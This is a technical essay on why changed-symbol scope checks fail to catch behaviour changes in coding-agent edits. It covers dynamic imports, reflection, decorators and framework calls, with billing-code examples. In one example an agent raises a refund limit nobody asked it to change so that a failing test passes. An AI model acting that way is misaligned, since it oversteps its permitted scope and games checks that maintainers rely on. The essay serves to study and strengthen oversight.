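Clearer permissions help, but reviewers still need to examine behaviour. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* gives the files involved in a task one of four roles: editable, inspect-only, required or protected. A file can therefore be relevant to a task without being editable, and a file not mentioned in the request, such as a test, can be required. Across 40 tasks in one company's repository, the roles reduced extra edits from 56 to 22. The roles don't specify how to implement a change, so the researchers graded the behaviour of each patch separately. The number of fully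 acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18, but the other 22 patches had missing behaviour, defects, regression risks or missing tests. Each task ran only once per condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule. A maintainer can work around this on a particular task by writing down the permitted effects as well as the symbols: "Amounts that end in exactly half a cent round up, and every other result keeps its value and type." The string version breaks that rule. But a list of symbols can't express the rule, and a tool that enforced it would have to compare what the old and new programs do.

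### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no tool can compute B exactly for every program and every edit.

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. "Returns the square of its input" is a semantic property, while "contains an `if` statement" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By the theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning no procedure can finish and give the right answer for every program.

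The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case. Now suppose that a tool could decide some non-trivial semantic property. A program that runs forever on every input either has the property or lacks it. Assume that it lacks it (if not, the same argument works for the opposite property). Some other program, `p`, must have the property, because the property is non-trivial. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write a new program:

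```python
def t(n):
    a(i)
    return p(n)
```

If `a` finishes on `i`, `t` returns what `p` returns, so `t` has the property. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns anything, so it lacks the property. Using the tool to check `t` would therefore reveal whether `a` finishes on `i`, without running either program. This would solve the halting problem, so the tool can't exist.

The theorem applies directly to edits. Behaving the same as the old billing program is a semantic property, and it is non-trivial because the old version has it and a version that pays every refund twice doesn't. So no tool can correctly tell, for every edit, whether the new version behaves the same. For example, an edit might insert the line `a(i)` at the top of `round_total`, where `a` does a long calculation and has no other effect. If the calculation finishes, every invoice is the same as before, though perhaps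 slower to appear, but if it doesn't, the first invoice never appears.

The test C ⊆ A is decidable, but the exact set of behaviour changes is undecidable even for the language Horwitz studied, which had only simple variables, assignments, conditionals, loops and output.

The theorem rules out only a single procedure that answers correctly for every program, and many particular edits are easy to analyse. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a tool could in principle check them all, but almost any useful program has far too many to check in practice.

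### What the theorem allows

One way around the theorem is to accept errors in only one direction. A sound analysis covers every behaviour the program can show, but also includes some that it can't. Applied to edits, it would produce a set containing all of B and possibly other symbols. If that set included nothing outside A, the maintainer could be confident that no symbol outside A had changed behaviour. C can't give that assurance because it can leave out symbols like `issue_refund`.

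Horwitz computes a set of this kind for her small language. The drawback is false positives. Dataflow analysis, a standard technique, starts at the edited lines and follows their values wherever they might go. In the example program from Gyori and colleagues, it marks every statement in several procedures, though only one untouched line behaves differently. Their prototype first works out which values are equal in both versions and doesn't follow those any further. On 322 real changes, this made the set of possibly affected statements 35% smaller on average, but a maintainer might still have a long list to read after a small edit.

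A second option is to restrict the language. If the maintainer had declared that `round_total` returns a `Decimal`, a type checker would have rejected the string version without running the code. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because a type checker inspects how the code is written and may reject programs that would have worked.

Teams can also rewrite existing code to make it easier to analyse. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) tested this on 47 places in Java applications where call-graph tools had missed a call. A coding agent rewrote the code responsible, and in 30 cases the new version passed its tests and the gap in the call graph was gone. Another agent had generated the tests, so passing them is evidence, but not proof, that the rewrites preserved behaviour. An agent with permission to change only `round_total` would also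 leave its scope if it rewrote code elsewhere in this way.

The theorem also allows proofs about particular changes, such as a proof that renaming `total` to `rounded` in `format_total` leaves every result the same.

### Sound and "soundy" tools

In practice, tools that analyse whole programs are rarely sound. Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program tool they knew of deliberately made unsound choices. Developers generally know how to handle difficult language features soundly, but choose not to because the results would be useless.

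JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs a string as code. If the string arrives only at runtime, a sound tool has to allow for any code, including code that replaces other functions, so almost any edit might affect almost any function. Such results also become so large that the tool may be too slow to use. A practical tool may therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing, unless it can work out the string beforehand. Java has a similar problem with `Class.forName`, which finds a class by a name given as a string. In lecture slides, Smaragdakis dismisses the option of returning every possible class as "too imprecise".

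Livshits and colleagues call a tool "soundy" if it handles most of the language soundly but deliberately leaves out a few features that experts know to be difficult. They don't consider this a failure, and they point out that many uses tolerate it. If an editor's autocomplete misses a function, for example, the programmer types the name. They complain that developers and researchers often mention the omissions only in passing, so a casual reader thinks the analysis is sound. They also argue that the omitted features are not rare. Very few large JavaScript programs, for instance, avoid `eval`.

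Errors matter more in a scope check than in autocomplete, because the maintainer relies on the check to find effects that nobody is looking for. An article in *Communications of the ACM* argues that false alarms generally do less damage than missed errors, and that seems right for the refund code. A check could at least list the features it ignores and where the repository uses them.

For Java and C#, Livshits and colleagues list reflection among the features that analyses commonly ignore, and warn that ignoring it can hide much of the code from the analysis. The same problem affects dynamic languages such as Python, in which programs can change a great deal while they run. According to *SEA* (2017), most analyses of dynamic languages don't consider reflection at all, which makes them unsound. In Python, a program can use a name in a string to load a module with `importlib.import_module`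 or find a function with `getattr`.

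## Dynamic imports and reflection

A dynamic import loads a module whose name the program computes while it runs. Reflection is a broader term for finding, calling or altering parts of a program through names or objects obtained at runtime. Most uses are ordinary, such as loading the plug-ins a user has installed or picking a payment provider from a settings file. But both techniques make it harder to tell from the source which code will run.

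### From a name to running code

When Python reaches `import_module("billing.rounding.half_up")`, it does the following:

1. It looks up the name in `sys.modules`, a table of the modules this process has already loaded. If the module is there, Python returns it and runs nothing.
2. Otherwise it loads the parent packages `billing` and `billing.rounding`, which runs their `__init__.py` files if they haven't run yet.
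3. It searches a list of locations for the module and creates an empty module object.
4. It runs the module's top-level statements in order, then returns the module.

An ordinary `import` statement goes through the same steps as `import_module`, but it contains the module's name as part of its syntax, so any parser can read the name. `import_module` receives the name as a value, so the syntax tree shows only a call with some expression as its argument.

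`getattr(rounding, "apply")` is equivalent to `rounding.apply`. If the object is a module, Python looks among the names the module defines. For most other objects, it also searches the object's class and parent classes. Rhodes (2019), in *When Python Practices Go Wrong*, recommends `getattr` over `eval` when an attribute's name isn't known until runtime. That also helps analysis, because `getattr` looks up one attribute of one object, while `eval` can run any code.

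In Java, `Class.forName("billing.HalfUp")` uses a class loader, the component that finds compiled classes, to get the class with that name. Java then runs the class's static initialisers if they haven't run before, much as Python runs a module's top-level statements. The program can create an object with `newInstance` and call a method on it, either directly or by name.

In each case the string determines which code runs. If a tool can't determine the string's possible values, it can't build a correct call graph or predict what a change to the string will do. Sometimes even the exact name isn't enough, because the file it refers to depends on the search locations. Chen and Li (2026), in *Python Import as an Execution Boundary*, collected 1,429 import-related bugs that developers had fixed in Python projects. Of these, 177 involved import resolution or shadowing, in which one module hides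 another of the same name.

### How much a tool can know about the name

The difficulty depends on where the name comes from. Here are four versions of the same call:

```python
# a constant
import_module("billing.rounding.half_up")

# a short list
import_module("billing.rounding." + ("half_up" if retail else "half_even"))

# configuration
import_module(settings["rounding_module"])

# outside input
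import_module("billing.rounding." + request.args["mode"])
```

A static analysis tool can resolve a constant module name passed to `import_module` as easily as an ordinary import, if it is built to handle that function. A tool that only looks for `import` statements will miss the call.

When the list has only two values, the tool can work out both and draw an arrow to each module. It usually can't determine which module a particular run will load, so it may report an effect that never happens on the maintainer's server, but that false positive is tolerable with only two candidates.

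If the name comes from configuration, the tool can read it from the settings file, but only if it has been told which file and key to use. The result holds only for the settings in the repository. The production server may have different settings or take the value from an environment variable. If the agent edits the settings file, the diff shows the edit, but a changed-symbol check that parses only Python finds no changed symbol, so it should report the file as unknown.

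When the name comes from a web request, the repository doesn't show which module the code will import. The tool can still use the fixed part of the string to limit the candidates to modules under `billing.rounding`. If the code first checks the value against a list of allowed modes, the tool can narrow the candidates to the modules for those modes. Without a fixed prefix or a check, the code could import any module that Python can find on the machine where it runs.

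### A refund rule that loads with the rounding module

Suppose the billing service is arranged a little differently from before. `round_total` loads its rounding module by name. `issue_refund` no longer calls `round_total`, because its callers pass it an amount already in whole cents, but it applies any refund rules that other modules have registered:

```python
# billing/totals.py
def round_total(amount):
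    rounding = import_module("billing.rounding.half_even")
    return rounding.apply(amount)

# billing/refunds.py
RULES = []

def issue_refund(payment, amount):
    for rule in RULES:
        amount = rule(amount)
    gateway.send(payment.customer, amount)
```

The project already has a module called `half_up`, which nothing loads any more. A colleague wrote it years ago for shops that paid refunds in cash and didn't keep one-cent or two-cent coins.

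```python
# billing/rounding/half_up.py
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_CEILING, ROUND_HALF_UP
from billing import refunds

CENT = Decimal("0.01")

def apply(amount):
    return amount.quantize(CENT, rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)

def up_to_five_cents(refund):
    return (refund / 5).quantize(CENT, rounding=ROUND_CEILING) * 5

refunds.RULES.append(up_to_five_cents)
```

The maintainer asks for half-cents to round up, and the agent sensibly reuses the existing module:

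```diff
 def round_total(amount):
-    rounding = import_module("billing.rounding.half_even")
+    rounding = import_module("billing.rounding.half_up")
     return rounding.apply(amount)
```

The next invoice for 10.125 correctly comes to 10.13. But loading the module also ran its last line, which added a rule to `RULES`. From then on, the same process pays a refund of 10.13 as 10.15. The changed-symbol check lists only `round_total`, which the agent had permission to edit, so it reports no violation.

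The first two premises hold here, since the diff contains the edit and the changed line belongs to `round_total`. Premise 3 fails. `issue_refund` is untouched but behaves differently, and its only link to the edit runs through a string, a module's top-level code and a shared list, none of which the check follows.

The side effect also makes the change hard to catch by testing. A process that hasn't rounded an invoice since it started still pays 10.13, so the amount depends on what the process did earlier. If the refund tests run alone, nothing loads `half_up` and the tests pass. If an invoice test runs first in the same process, a refund test might fail, but not if it uses a round amount such as 10.00, which the rule doesn't change.

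An ordinary `import` of `half_up` would have run the same last line. The side effect comes from importing, and the computed name only makes it harder to find. A tool could resolve the constant and still miss the refund rule if it tracked only the names an import provides and didn't analyze the code the import runs.

Registration or caching during import accounted for 17 of the 1,429 bugs in Chen and Li's data. In 1,347 cases, the problem began while Python was loading modules, and 97.6% of those stopped or disrupted the program. The data probably undercount less visible bugs, such as a refund that is two cents too high, because they cover bugs that developers found and fixed, and developers may not notice an error that small.

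Of the 1,347 cases, 15 ran their relevant code through dynamic loading. In 13 of these, the code used or changed a capability of the process, such as access to files, the network or security settings. Ordinary module and package loading had such effects in 20 of 1,324 cases. The contrast is large, but the 15 dynamic-loading cases are a small sample and all began with a program discovering plug-ins, so it may not apply to a function that picks a rounding module.

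Existing tools detect the structure of imports better than their timing. Chen and Li built pairs of small programs, one with a bug and one with the fix. Pylint, a tool that searches Python code for errors, reported all 30 circular imports it was supposed to find, but in 70% of those pairs it gave the same warning after the fix. Many real fixes only change when an import happens, for instance by moving it into a function. An agent that makes this kind of fix changes when the imported module's top-level code runs, even though the two files still depend on each other.

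### How common hard-to-resolve reflection is

In *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection*, Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017) studied 461 open-source Java projects, chosen to cover a wide range of sizes, ages and activity levels. Of the 457 they could parse, 356 (78%) used at least one reflection feature that makes static analysis harder, such as loading a class or calling a method chosen at runtime, so a tool can't ignore reflection in those projects. Only 17 used no reflection at all.

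A project counts towards the 78% if it has even one such use, so the figure doesn't show how many of its calls are affected. Landman reviews an earlier study of about 1,300 Android apps in which 73% called methods through reflection, but those calls made up only 0.07% of all calls to the programming interface. For a scope check, even one unresolved call can matter if it leads to the refund code, though one that only formats a log message is harmless. The 78% also leaves out reflection in the projects' libraries, because it covers only each project's own source.

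Another study in the review examined how 150 Android apps supply the names of the classes and methods they look up by reflection. Of these apps, 17.3% used only constant strings, 25.3% used a single variable, and 38.7% used more than one. A variable may be easy to resolve, for example if its value is a constant set on the line above. But a tool that handles only literal strings would fail to resolve some names in many of these apps.

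The evidence for Python is more mixed. In *Complex Python Features in the Wild*, Yang, Milanova and Hirzel (2022) report that developers don't often use the dynamic features that interfere with static analysis, though decorators are surprisingly widespread. In *Evaluating the dynamic behaviour of Python applications*, Holkner and Harland (2009) measured 24 programs as they ran and found that most dynamic activity occurred at startup, though they couldn't entirely discount later activity. Landman, citing their study among others, concludes that programs in dynamic languages use reflection frequently and that tools often can't resolve it completely.

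These findings can both be true, because "infrequent" can describe the share of code and "frequent" the share of projects. Holkner and Harland's result is mildly encouraging for a scope check. If a program does most of its dynamic loading at startup, a tool can start the program and record what it loaded. That tool would miss the invoice example, because `round_total` doesn't load its module until the first invoice.

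### Resolving the names, and what it costs

String analysis works out which values a string can take by following it through the program. *NoCFG* (Abadi, Shemer and colleagues, 2021) describes a call-graph tool for Python and other languages that can do this for common uses of `getattr`. The tool tracks literal strings but discards the program's conditions, so it would treat both branches of an `if` as possible. Abadi and colleagues call the method sound but add that they don't handle every edge case of the language, which makes it soundy in the sense of Livshits and colleagues.

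A scope check could run a string analysis before and after the edit and compare the results. In the invoice example, `half_up` would appear as a newly loaded module, and the tool could read its top-level code. The tool would then have to track `up_to_five_cents` into the list and out again in `issue_refund`. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a related tool for Python that records which functions each variable can refer to, including functions passed as arguments. The paper lists `eval` and classes modified at runtime among the challenges.

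String analysis can't recover a value that isn't in the code. It also has difficulty when a program searches through many methods and uses a test to choose one, because the tool would have to predict the result. Landman and colleagues found this kind of code in 48% of the Java projects they studied.

Java code offers other clues. *Reflection Analysis for Java* approximates the targets of reflective calls with points-to information, which records the objects each variable can refer to. Many tools also use casts, where the programmer states an object's expected type. If a program creates an object by reflection and immediately casts it to `Target`, a tool can assume that the object is a `Target` or a subclass, even if it can't determine the string. The assumption fails if the program is written to handle failed casts and keep running, but Landman and colleagues found this pattern in only 4%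 of projects.

Another approach is to run the program and record what each reflective call reaches. TamiFlex does this for Java. Eric Bodden announced it in *Taming Reflection* (2010), and he and his colleagues published a paper on it in 2011. TamiFlex passes the recorded targets to a static tool such as Soot, which can then analyse the program as if the code called those targets directly. It also handles custom class loaders, which can fetch classes from places the static tool doesn't search.

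A recording covers only the runs somebody made. If no test rounds an invoice, the billing service's recording won't contain a rounding module. A recording also goes out of date when the code changes. One made before the agent's edit would show `half_even`, so the tool has to record again after every edit, with inputs that reach the edited lines. This makes the tool much slower than a changed-symbol check.

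A more cautious tool can treat every candidate as reachable, which works well when there are few candidates. If `billing.rounding` holds six modules and the tool treats all of them as loadable by `round_total`, it will find the refund rule. But it would give the same warning before the edit and after every later edit to `round_total`, however harmless. Without the prefix, the candidates would include every installed library. According to the documentation of WALA, a Java analysis framework, reflection and the size of libraries make it "very difficult" to scale points-to analysis to modern programs (quoted in Li et al., 2017). The list of candidates is also accurate only if the tool runs with the same modules installed as the production server.

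The last option is to ban computed names. A check can search the syntax tree for calls to `import_module` and `getattr` and reject any where the name passed in isn't a constant. The maintainer would then import the rounding modules explicitly and choose between them with an `if`. The ban is easy to enforce and makes the code easier to read, but it doesn't work for programs that depend on plug-ins, and the check doesn't cover code inside libraries. Switching to explicit imports can also change behaviour. If the maintainer imports both rounding modules at the top of `totals.py`, Python runs the top-level code of both when it loads the file, so the refund rule would be active whichever way the service rounds. To avoid that, the maintainer would have to keep the imports inside the branches or move the registration into a function that the program calls explicitly.

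Landman's advice to Java developers is less drastic. It includes keeping casts close to reflective calls and avoiding dynamic proxies, which are objects that pass every method call to a general-purpose handler. All the static-analysis approaches in the literature review assumed that programs don't use dynamic proxies, but 21% of the projects used them.

### CGRizz: finding out why a call is missing

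Users of a call-graph tool often don't know which names it failed to resolve. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, present CGRizz, a system that looks for the causes of missing calls and adds warnings about them to the tool. Their running example is a short Java program:

```java
String className = "Target";
Class<?> cls = Class.forName(className);
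Object obj = cls.newInstance();
((Target) obj).hello();
```

A person can see at once that this calls `Target.hello()`, but OPAL, an established Java analysis framework, leaves the call out of its graph even with all its reflection settings on. The relevant OPAL code accepts the argument of `Class.forName` only if it is a string constant. Here the argument is a variable, so OPAL skips the call without warning the user. A given tool may therefore miss calls that static analysis could resolve in principle.

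CGRizz builds two call graphs, a static one from the source code and a dynamic one from running the program. It then collects the calls that happened at runtime but are missing from the static graph. For each missing call, a language-model agent reads the code of both the program and the analysis tool, then proposes which pattern in the program the tool couldn't handle and where in the tool's code the analysis went wrong.

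Since the agent may be mistaken, CGRizz requires three kinds of evidence before it accepts the cause:

- Extra code added to the program detects the suspected pattern as the program runs, and links it to the missing call.
- A small test program with the same pattern makes the tool miss a call in the same way.
- A warning inserted at the suspected place in the tool appears when the tool analyses the test program.

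If a check fails, the agents get feedback and try again a limited number of times. Reflection near a missing call isn't always the reason the call is missing. In one case, WALA missed a call because, in the configuration used, it had no model of how values go into a map and come out again. The agent first blamed reflection because the program had created an object from a class chosen at runtime, but the evidence didn't support that explanation.

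Rafieian and colleagues tested CGRizz on WALA, OPAL and a third framework, Soot, with small test programs and real applications. There were 1,459 missing calls. The agents analysed 151 successfully, at about 30 minutes per call, and the researchers checked these by hand and agreed with the cause in every case. CGRizz matched another 1,227 to causes it had already confirmed, which takes much less work but is less reliable. When the researchers had it analyse 100 of these from scratch, 86 had the same cause as their assigned group. For the remaining 81 calls, all in the real applications, one of the steps failed.

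The researchers sent 12 reports to the tools' maintainers. Soot's maintainers confirmed four of the five reports they received and fixed three. WALA's maintainers confirmed two and said a third was a deliberate compromise, which they agreed to document better. OPAL's maintainers confirmed one of their two, which they had already fixed in a newer release.

For someone checking an agent's edit, the warnings may be more useful than the fixes. CGRizz combines them into a modified version of each tool, which can analyse new programs without running them. On eight applications not used to build the warnings, they flagged 5 of 6 known causes of missing calls for WALA, 9 of 12 for Soot and 9 of 11 for OPAL. From such a warning, a maintainer would at least know that the program contains a class lookup the tool couldn't resolve. Rafieian and colleagues don't report how many warnings were false alarms.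 They couldn't measure this fairly because a call that never happened in their runs might still happen in others. The warnings also have to be learned from realistic programs. Those learned from the small test programs alone would have covered only 2.9% of the missing calls in the real applications.

The coding agent in the rewriting test described earlier also used CGRizz's reports, and it closed 30 of 47 gaps. For Soot, the agent rewrote a chain of reflective calls that opened a network connection so that the code creates the connection object directly, which recovered 31 missing calls. For WALA, it replaced a reflective read of a field with an ordinary method call, which recovered four.

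The OPAL example also recovered four, but it shows how such a rewrite can cause problems later. The original code got all the values of an enumeration, a type with a fixed list of values, from Java and looped over them. The agent wrote the values out in an array instead. This behaves the same today, but if a developer later adds a value to the enumeration, the new loop will miss it, while the old one would have included it. Tests written at the time of the rewrite can't easily catch this. The remaining 17 gaps involved either library features that the agent couldn't safely replace or behaviour that no tool could determine without running the program.

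CGRizz might not help with the refund rule even if the billing service were written in Java. A Java class that registered the rule when it was loaded would do so in a static initialiser. The researchers excluded calls to static initialisers, along with other calls that the Java runtime makes on its own, because they don't come from a line in the program that a developer could point to.

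## Decorators and framework registration

The refund rule in the last example took effect because a line of code added a function to a list. Python programmers often write that kind of registration as a decorator, a function applied to a definition. A decorator goes on its own line above the definition, after an `@` sign:

```python
@logged
def issue_refund(payment, amount):
    gateway.send(payment.customer, amount)
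```

This has almost the same effect as defining `issue_refund` without the first line and then running `issue_refund = logged(issue_refund)`. The name `issue_refund` then refers to whatever `logged` returned, which may not be the function written in the source code.

In Batchelder's *Issue34876* (2018), a report on Python's issue tracker, Serhiy Storchaka explains that Python evaluates the decorator, creates the function, passes it to the decorator and binds the result to the function's name. This happens when the definition executes, which for most functions is when Python loads the module. If there are several decorators, Python applies the one nearest the `def` first. When Batchelder traced a function with three decorators, Python evaluated the decorator lines from top to bottom, then called the decorators from bottom to top.

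### Wrapping, replacing and registering

A wrapping decorator returns a new function that calls the original and does something extra, such as writing to a log. A replacing decorator returns something that may behave differently from the original. Python's built-in `property`, for example, turns a method into an attribute, so reading `payment.total` can run code even though the expression doesn't look like a call. A registering decorator stores the function somewhere and usually returns it unchanged. In the web framework Flask, `@app.route("/refunds")` adds the function to a table of web addresses.

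The order matters when a function has decorators of different types:

```python
@login_required
@app.route("/refunds", methods=["POST"])
def refund_page():
    ...
```

Anyone can reach `/refunds` without logging in, even though the page appears to require a login, because Flask registers the plain function before `login_required` wraps it. Reversing the two decorator lines makes the login requirement work. An edit that swaps them can therefore add or remove a login requirement without changing the function's body.

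### Edits to the decorator line

Suppose `issue_refund` has a decorator that refuses refunds above a limit:

```
14  @limit(500)
15  def issue_refund(payment, amount):
16      gateway.send(payment.customer, amount)
```

While fixing `round_total`, the agent runs the tests, sees that a refund of 800 fails, and raises the limit to 1000, which the maintainer didn't ask for. The only changed line in `refunds.py` is the decorator on line 14, but Python's standard parser gives the range of `issue_refund` as lines 15 and 16. A tool that matches changed lines to these ranges finds no enclosing function. If it ignores such lines, it reports no problem. If it treats the top level of the file as a symbol, it reports a change there instead of in `issue_refund`. It won't give that warning either if the maintainer has authorized top-level changes so that the agent can add imports.

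In Python's `ast` module, which gives programs access to the syntax tree, the line range of a function definition leaves out its decorators. The documentation doesn't mention this. It defines `lineno` and `end_lineno` as the first and last lines of a node's source text and lists decorators among the parts of a function definition, so a reader could easily assume the range includes them.

In Python 3.7, a function's line range in the syntax tree started at its first decorator. *bpo-34876*, a change to CPython, the standard implementation of Python, moved the start to the `def` line in version 3.8. One of its tests has decorators on lines 1 and 2 and expects the function to start on line 3. According to the accompanying note, this is the only case in which part of a syntax tree can start before the node that contains it. The compiled function still records the first decorator's line as its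 first line, so Python has two starting lines for the same function.

A scope check that relies on `lineno` can give different results in different Python versions. In the mailing-list thread *Decoratored functions parsed differently by ast stdlib between 3.7 and 3.8*, a user reported this difference for a two-line example. Reedy (2021) replied that the example still gave the later line after further changes to Python's line numbering.

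The remedy is one line of code:

```python
start = min([node.lineno] + [d.lineno for d in node.decorator_list])
```

Once the range includes line 14, the tool compares the old and new trees of `issue_refund`. The decorators are part of the function's node, so the change from 500 to 1000 shows up. Without this correction, a tool can also report the class instead of the method when a method's decorator is edited, because the decorator's lines are inside the class's range.

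An earlier report on Python's tracker, *lineno and col_offset are wrong on function definitions with decorators*, suggested instead a separate node to hold both the decorators and the function. Python didn't adopt it, but tree-sitter, a parser that many code editors use, works this way. Its `decorated_definition` node contains the decorators and a `function_definition` node, which starts at the `def`. A tool that uses only the `function_definition` node's range misses the decorators, which the outer node's range includes.

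Developers do overlook the outer node. The code editor Zed failed to find test functions with decorators until *Add decorated function to pytest runnables* added a search pattern for `decorated_definition`. That pattern covered only functions at the top level of a file, so *Detect decorated pytest methods as runnable* later added one for methods in test classes. A symbol extractor published on docs.rs, a site for Rust packages, has special code to take the starting line from the outer node. The attribution error is therefore easy to fix, but a maintainer can't assume that a given tool is free of it. Changing a decorator's argument and running the check would show whether it is, and would take about a minute.

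### Edits to a shared decorator

A correct range doesn't help if the agent edits the decorator itself. Suppose the billing service has forty functions with `@logged` above them, including `issue_refund`. The maintainer asks the agent to make `logged` record failures as well as successes, and authorizes it to edit only `logged`:

```diff
 def logged(function):
     def wrapper(*args, **kwargs):
-        result = function(*args, **kwargs)
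+        try:
+            result = function(*args, **kwargs)
+        except Exception:
+            log.exception("%s failed", function.__name__)
+            return None
         log.info("%s finished", function.__name__)
         return result
     return wrapper
```

The log now contains the failures. But if the payment gateway rejects a refund and raises an error, `wrapper` catches it and returns `None`. `issue_refund` also returns `None` when it succeeds, so its caller can't distinguish a failed refund from a successful one. The web page then shows that the refund is on its way, but the customer never gets it. The agent should have written `raise` instead of `return None`, so that `wrapper` would log the error and then pass it to the caller.

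The changed-symbol check reports only `logged`, so the report is clean. But the new lines inside `logged` run whenever anything calls one of the forty functions it decorates. The second premise of the argument from a clean report, that the check assigns changed lines to every symbol they affect, is therefore false here.

A tool can reduce this problem by finding every use of `@logged` and adding those functions to C. It would then list `issue_refund` and 39 others. This is easy and probably worth doing, but it misses functions that the program wraps with an ordinary call, such as `pay = logged(pay)`, unless the tool looks for those too. It also produces the same forty warnings when the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the log message. The maintainer wanted all forty functions to log their failures, so the warnings wouldn't single out the lost error.

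In Java, similar code can apply to a function without any line above it. Spring, a popular Java web framework, supports aspect-oriented programming, in which a developer writes a pattern such as "every method in the refunds package" and Spring runs extra code around each matching method. Someone reading `issue_refund` would not see that the extra code runs, and searching for a decorator's name would not find it.

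### Functions that only a framework calls

In the `@logged` example, the repository still contains ordinary calls to `issue_refund`, but frameworks often call functions that no application code calls. The developer registers a function or puts it where the framework will look, and the framework calls it when a particular event occurs.

| Mechanism | What triggers the call | Where the evidence is |
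|---|---|---|
| Route table | A web request with a matching address | A decorator above the function, or a separate file that lists addresses and functions |
| Signal handler | An event, such as the program saving a payment | The line that registers the handler, and the import that loads its module |
| Middleware (code that runs around each request) | Every request, in a fixed order | Names in a settings file |
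| Test fixture (code that prepares what a test needs) | A test with a parameter of the same name, or every test if the fixture is automatic | The function's name and the folder its file is in |
| Java dependency injection | The framework creating an object, often at startup | Annotations (labels in the code), configuration files and the types of fields |

This evidence is usually in the repository, but a changed-symbol check doesn't connect it to the functions concerned. Suppose `email_receipt`, in `billing/handlers.py`, sends the customer a receipt whenever the program saves a payment. A decorator registers it, so it works only if something loads `handlers.py`. Django, another Python web framework, calls a method named `ready` at startup, and developers commonly load such files there. In the billing service, `ready` imports `handlers` and never uses the name again. The maintainer asks the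 agent to remove unused imports from `ready`. The agent deletes the line, as many code-quality tools would advise, and customers stop getting receipts. C contains only `ready`, and even before the edit, a call graph built from the application's code would have had no arrow to `email_receipt`.

Adding a fixture can change what existing tests check, even though their code stays the same. The Python test tool pytest looks for fixtures in files called `conftest.py`, and a fixture in a test's own folder overrides one of the same name in a parent folder. Suppose the maintainer asks for a fake payment gateway for some new refund tests, and the agent adds a fixture called `gateway` in `tests/refunds/conftest.py`. Older tests in that folder also have a `gateway` parameter. They used to get a stricter fake from `tests/conftest.py` that rejected duplicate refunds, but now they get the new one, which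 accepts everything. A test that sends an ordinary refund still passes, but it no longer fails if the program sends the same refund twice.

A list of middleware in a settings file presents the same problem as the computed module names in the previous section. Even if the check reports that the list has changed, it doesn't show which pages the change affects, and it may affect every page.

In Java dependency injection, the framework creates the objects a class needs and puts them into its fields. A field might have the annotation `@Inject` and the type `Rounding`, even though no application code assigns it a value. A tool that ignores the framework treats the field as empty, so it finds no method for the call `rounding.apply(amount)`. If an XML configuration file specifies which class to inject, an edit to that file can replace the rounding method for the whole service without changing any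 Java symbol.

A missing arrow in the call graph can hide more than one call, because static tools usually build the graph outward from the places where the program can start. If a tool doesn't know that the framework calls `refund_page`, it may also leave out everything that `refund_page` calls. *Model Generation For Java Frameworks* (2023) says that frameworks such as Android "become the main program". Some tools leave the choice of starting points to the user. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *JARVIS*, describe a Python call-graph tool that follows calls outward from a given function. For a web service, the user would have to give it the functions in the route table.

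A tool could in principle work out the calls by analysing the framework's code along with the application's, but frameworks are large and find application code through the same dynamic features that make the calls hard to trace. Huang and colleagues ran PyCG, the Python call-graph tool mentioned earlier, on six applications together with their libraries, and none of the runs finished. Four passed the 24-hour limit, one ran out of memory and one stopped with a recursion error. The alternative is to give the tool a description of the framework.

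### JackEE, a model of Java web frameworks

Antoniadis, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2020), in *Static analysis of Java enterprise applications*, took this approach for Java web applications. They report that the main analysis tools, run without customization on a realistic application of this sort, either cover almost none of its code or fail to finish. Their system, JackEE, adds rules about frameworks to an existing tool called Doop. It works roughly as follows:

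1. The rules read annotations, class relationships and XML files to find the methods that the framework calls. One rule, for example, marks every method with the Spring annotation `@RequestMapping`, which ties a method to a web address.
2. For each of these methods, JackEE invents an object to call it on and suitable objects to pass as arguments.
3. For each injected field, it records which object the framework would put there.
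4. Doop then follows the calls from these methods in its usual way.

Some rules also use what the analysis has found so far. In Spring, a program can get an object by name with `getBean(name)`. If Doop has determined which strings `name` can contain, JackEE looks up the matching classes and continues the analysis with them.

The researchers tested JackEE on eight applications, including content-management systems, an online shop platform and a small program for teaching web security. They measured the share of each application's methods that each tool marked as reachable, excluding abstract methods, which have no code of their own. Doop alone averaged 14.48%, and JackEE averaged 58.04%. On Alfresco, a content-management system with more than 9,000 classes of its own, the share rose from about 1.8% with Doop alone to 43.48% with JackEE, JackEE's lowest result. Doop reached 0.0% on pybbs, which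 registers its starting points with Spring annotations.

This is strong evidence that ignoring the framework can leave most of an application out of the call graph. It doesn't show that JackEE finds 58% of the code that really runs, because some of the methods it missed may be dead code and some of those it reached may never run. The researchers partly guarded against counting methods that never run by comparing a precise version of JackEE with the least precise version of Doop, which tends to count extra methods as reachable. They also report that Doop reaches 42.89% of methods on a standard set of desktop programs, even with TamiFlex recordings to help it with reflection. By that standard 58% is good, but a maintainer who wants to know whether an edit can affect refunds would still have a lot of code to check.

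JackEE is also much slower than a changed-symbol check. On a machine with 640 GB of memory, the precise analysis took 38 seconds on the smallest application, about two hours on Alfresco and about 28 hours on another content-management system, dotCMS. To reach those times, the researchers had to replace some of Java's standard data structures with simplified versions, because frameworks keep many unrelated objects in shared caches, which slows the analysis. The replacements made the precise analysis 5.9 times as fast on average.

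### Limits of framework models

JackEE partly solves the problem of framework calls that seem invisible to static analysis. These calls follow conventions, which can be encoded once for each framework and reused for every application. According to Antoniadis and colleagues, adding a framework is easy once the general vocabulary exists, and many of the rules in their paper are only a few lines long. *Jasmine* (2022) describes a similar model, an extension of the Java tool Soot that covers Spring's dependency injection and aspect-oriented programming. For Python, the package *pecto-python 0.1.1* also models frameworks, reading the names and arguments of decorators such as `app.get` in programs that use FastAPI, Flask or Django.

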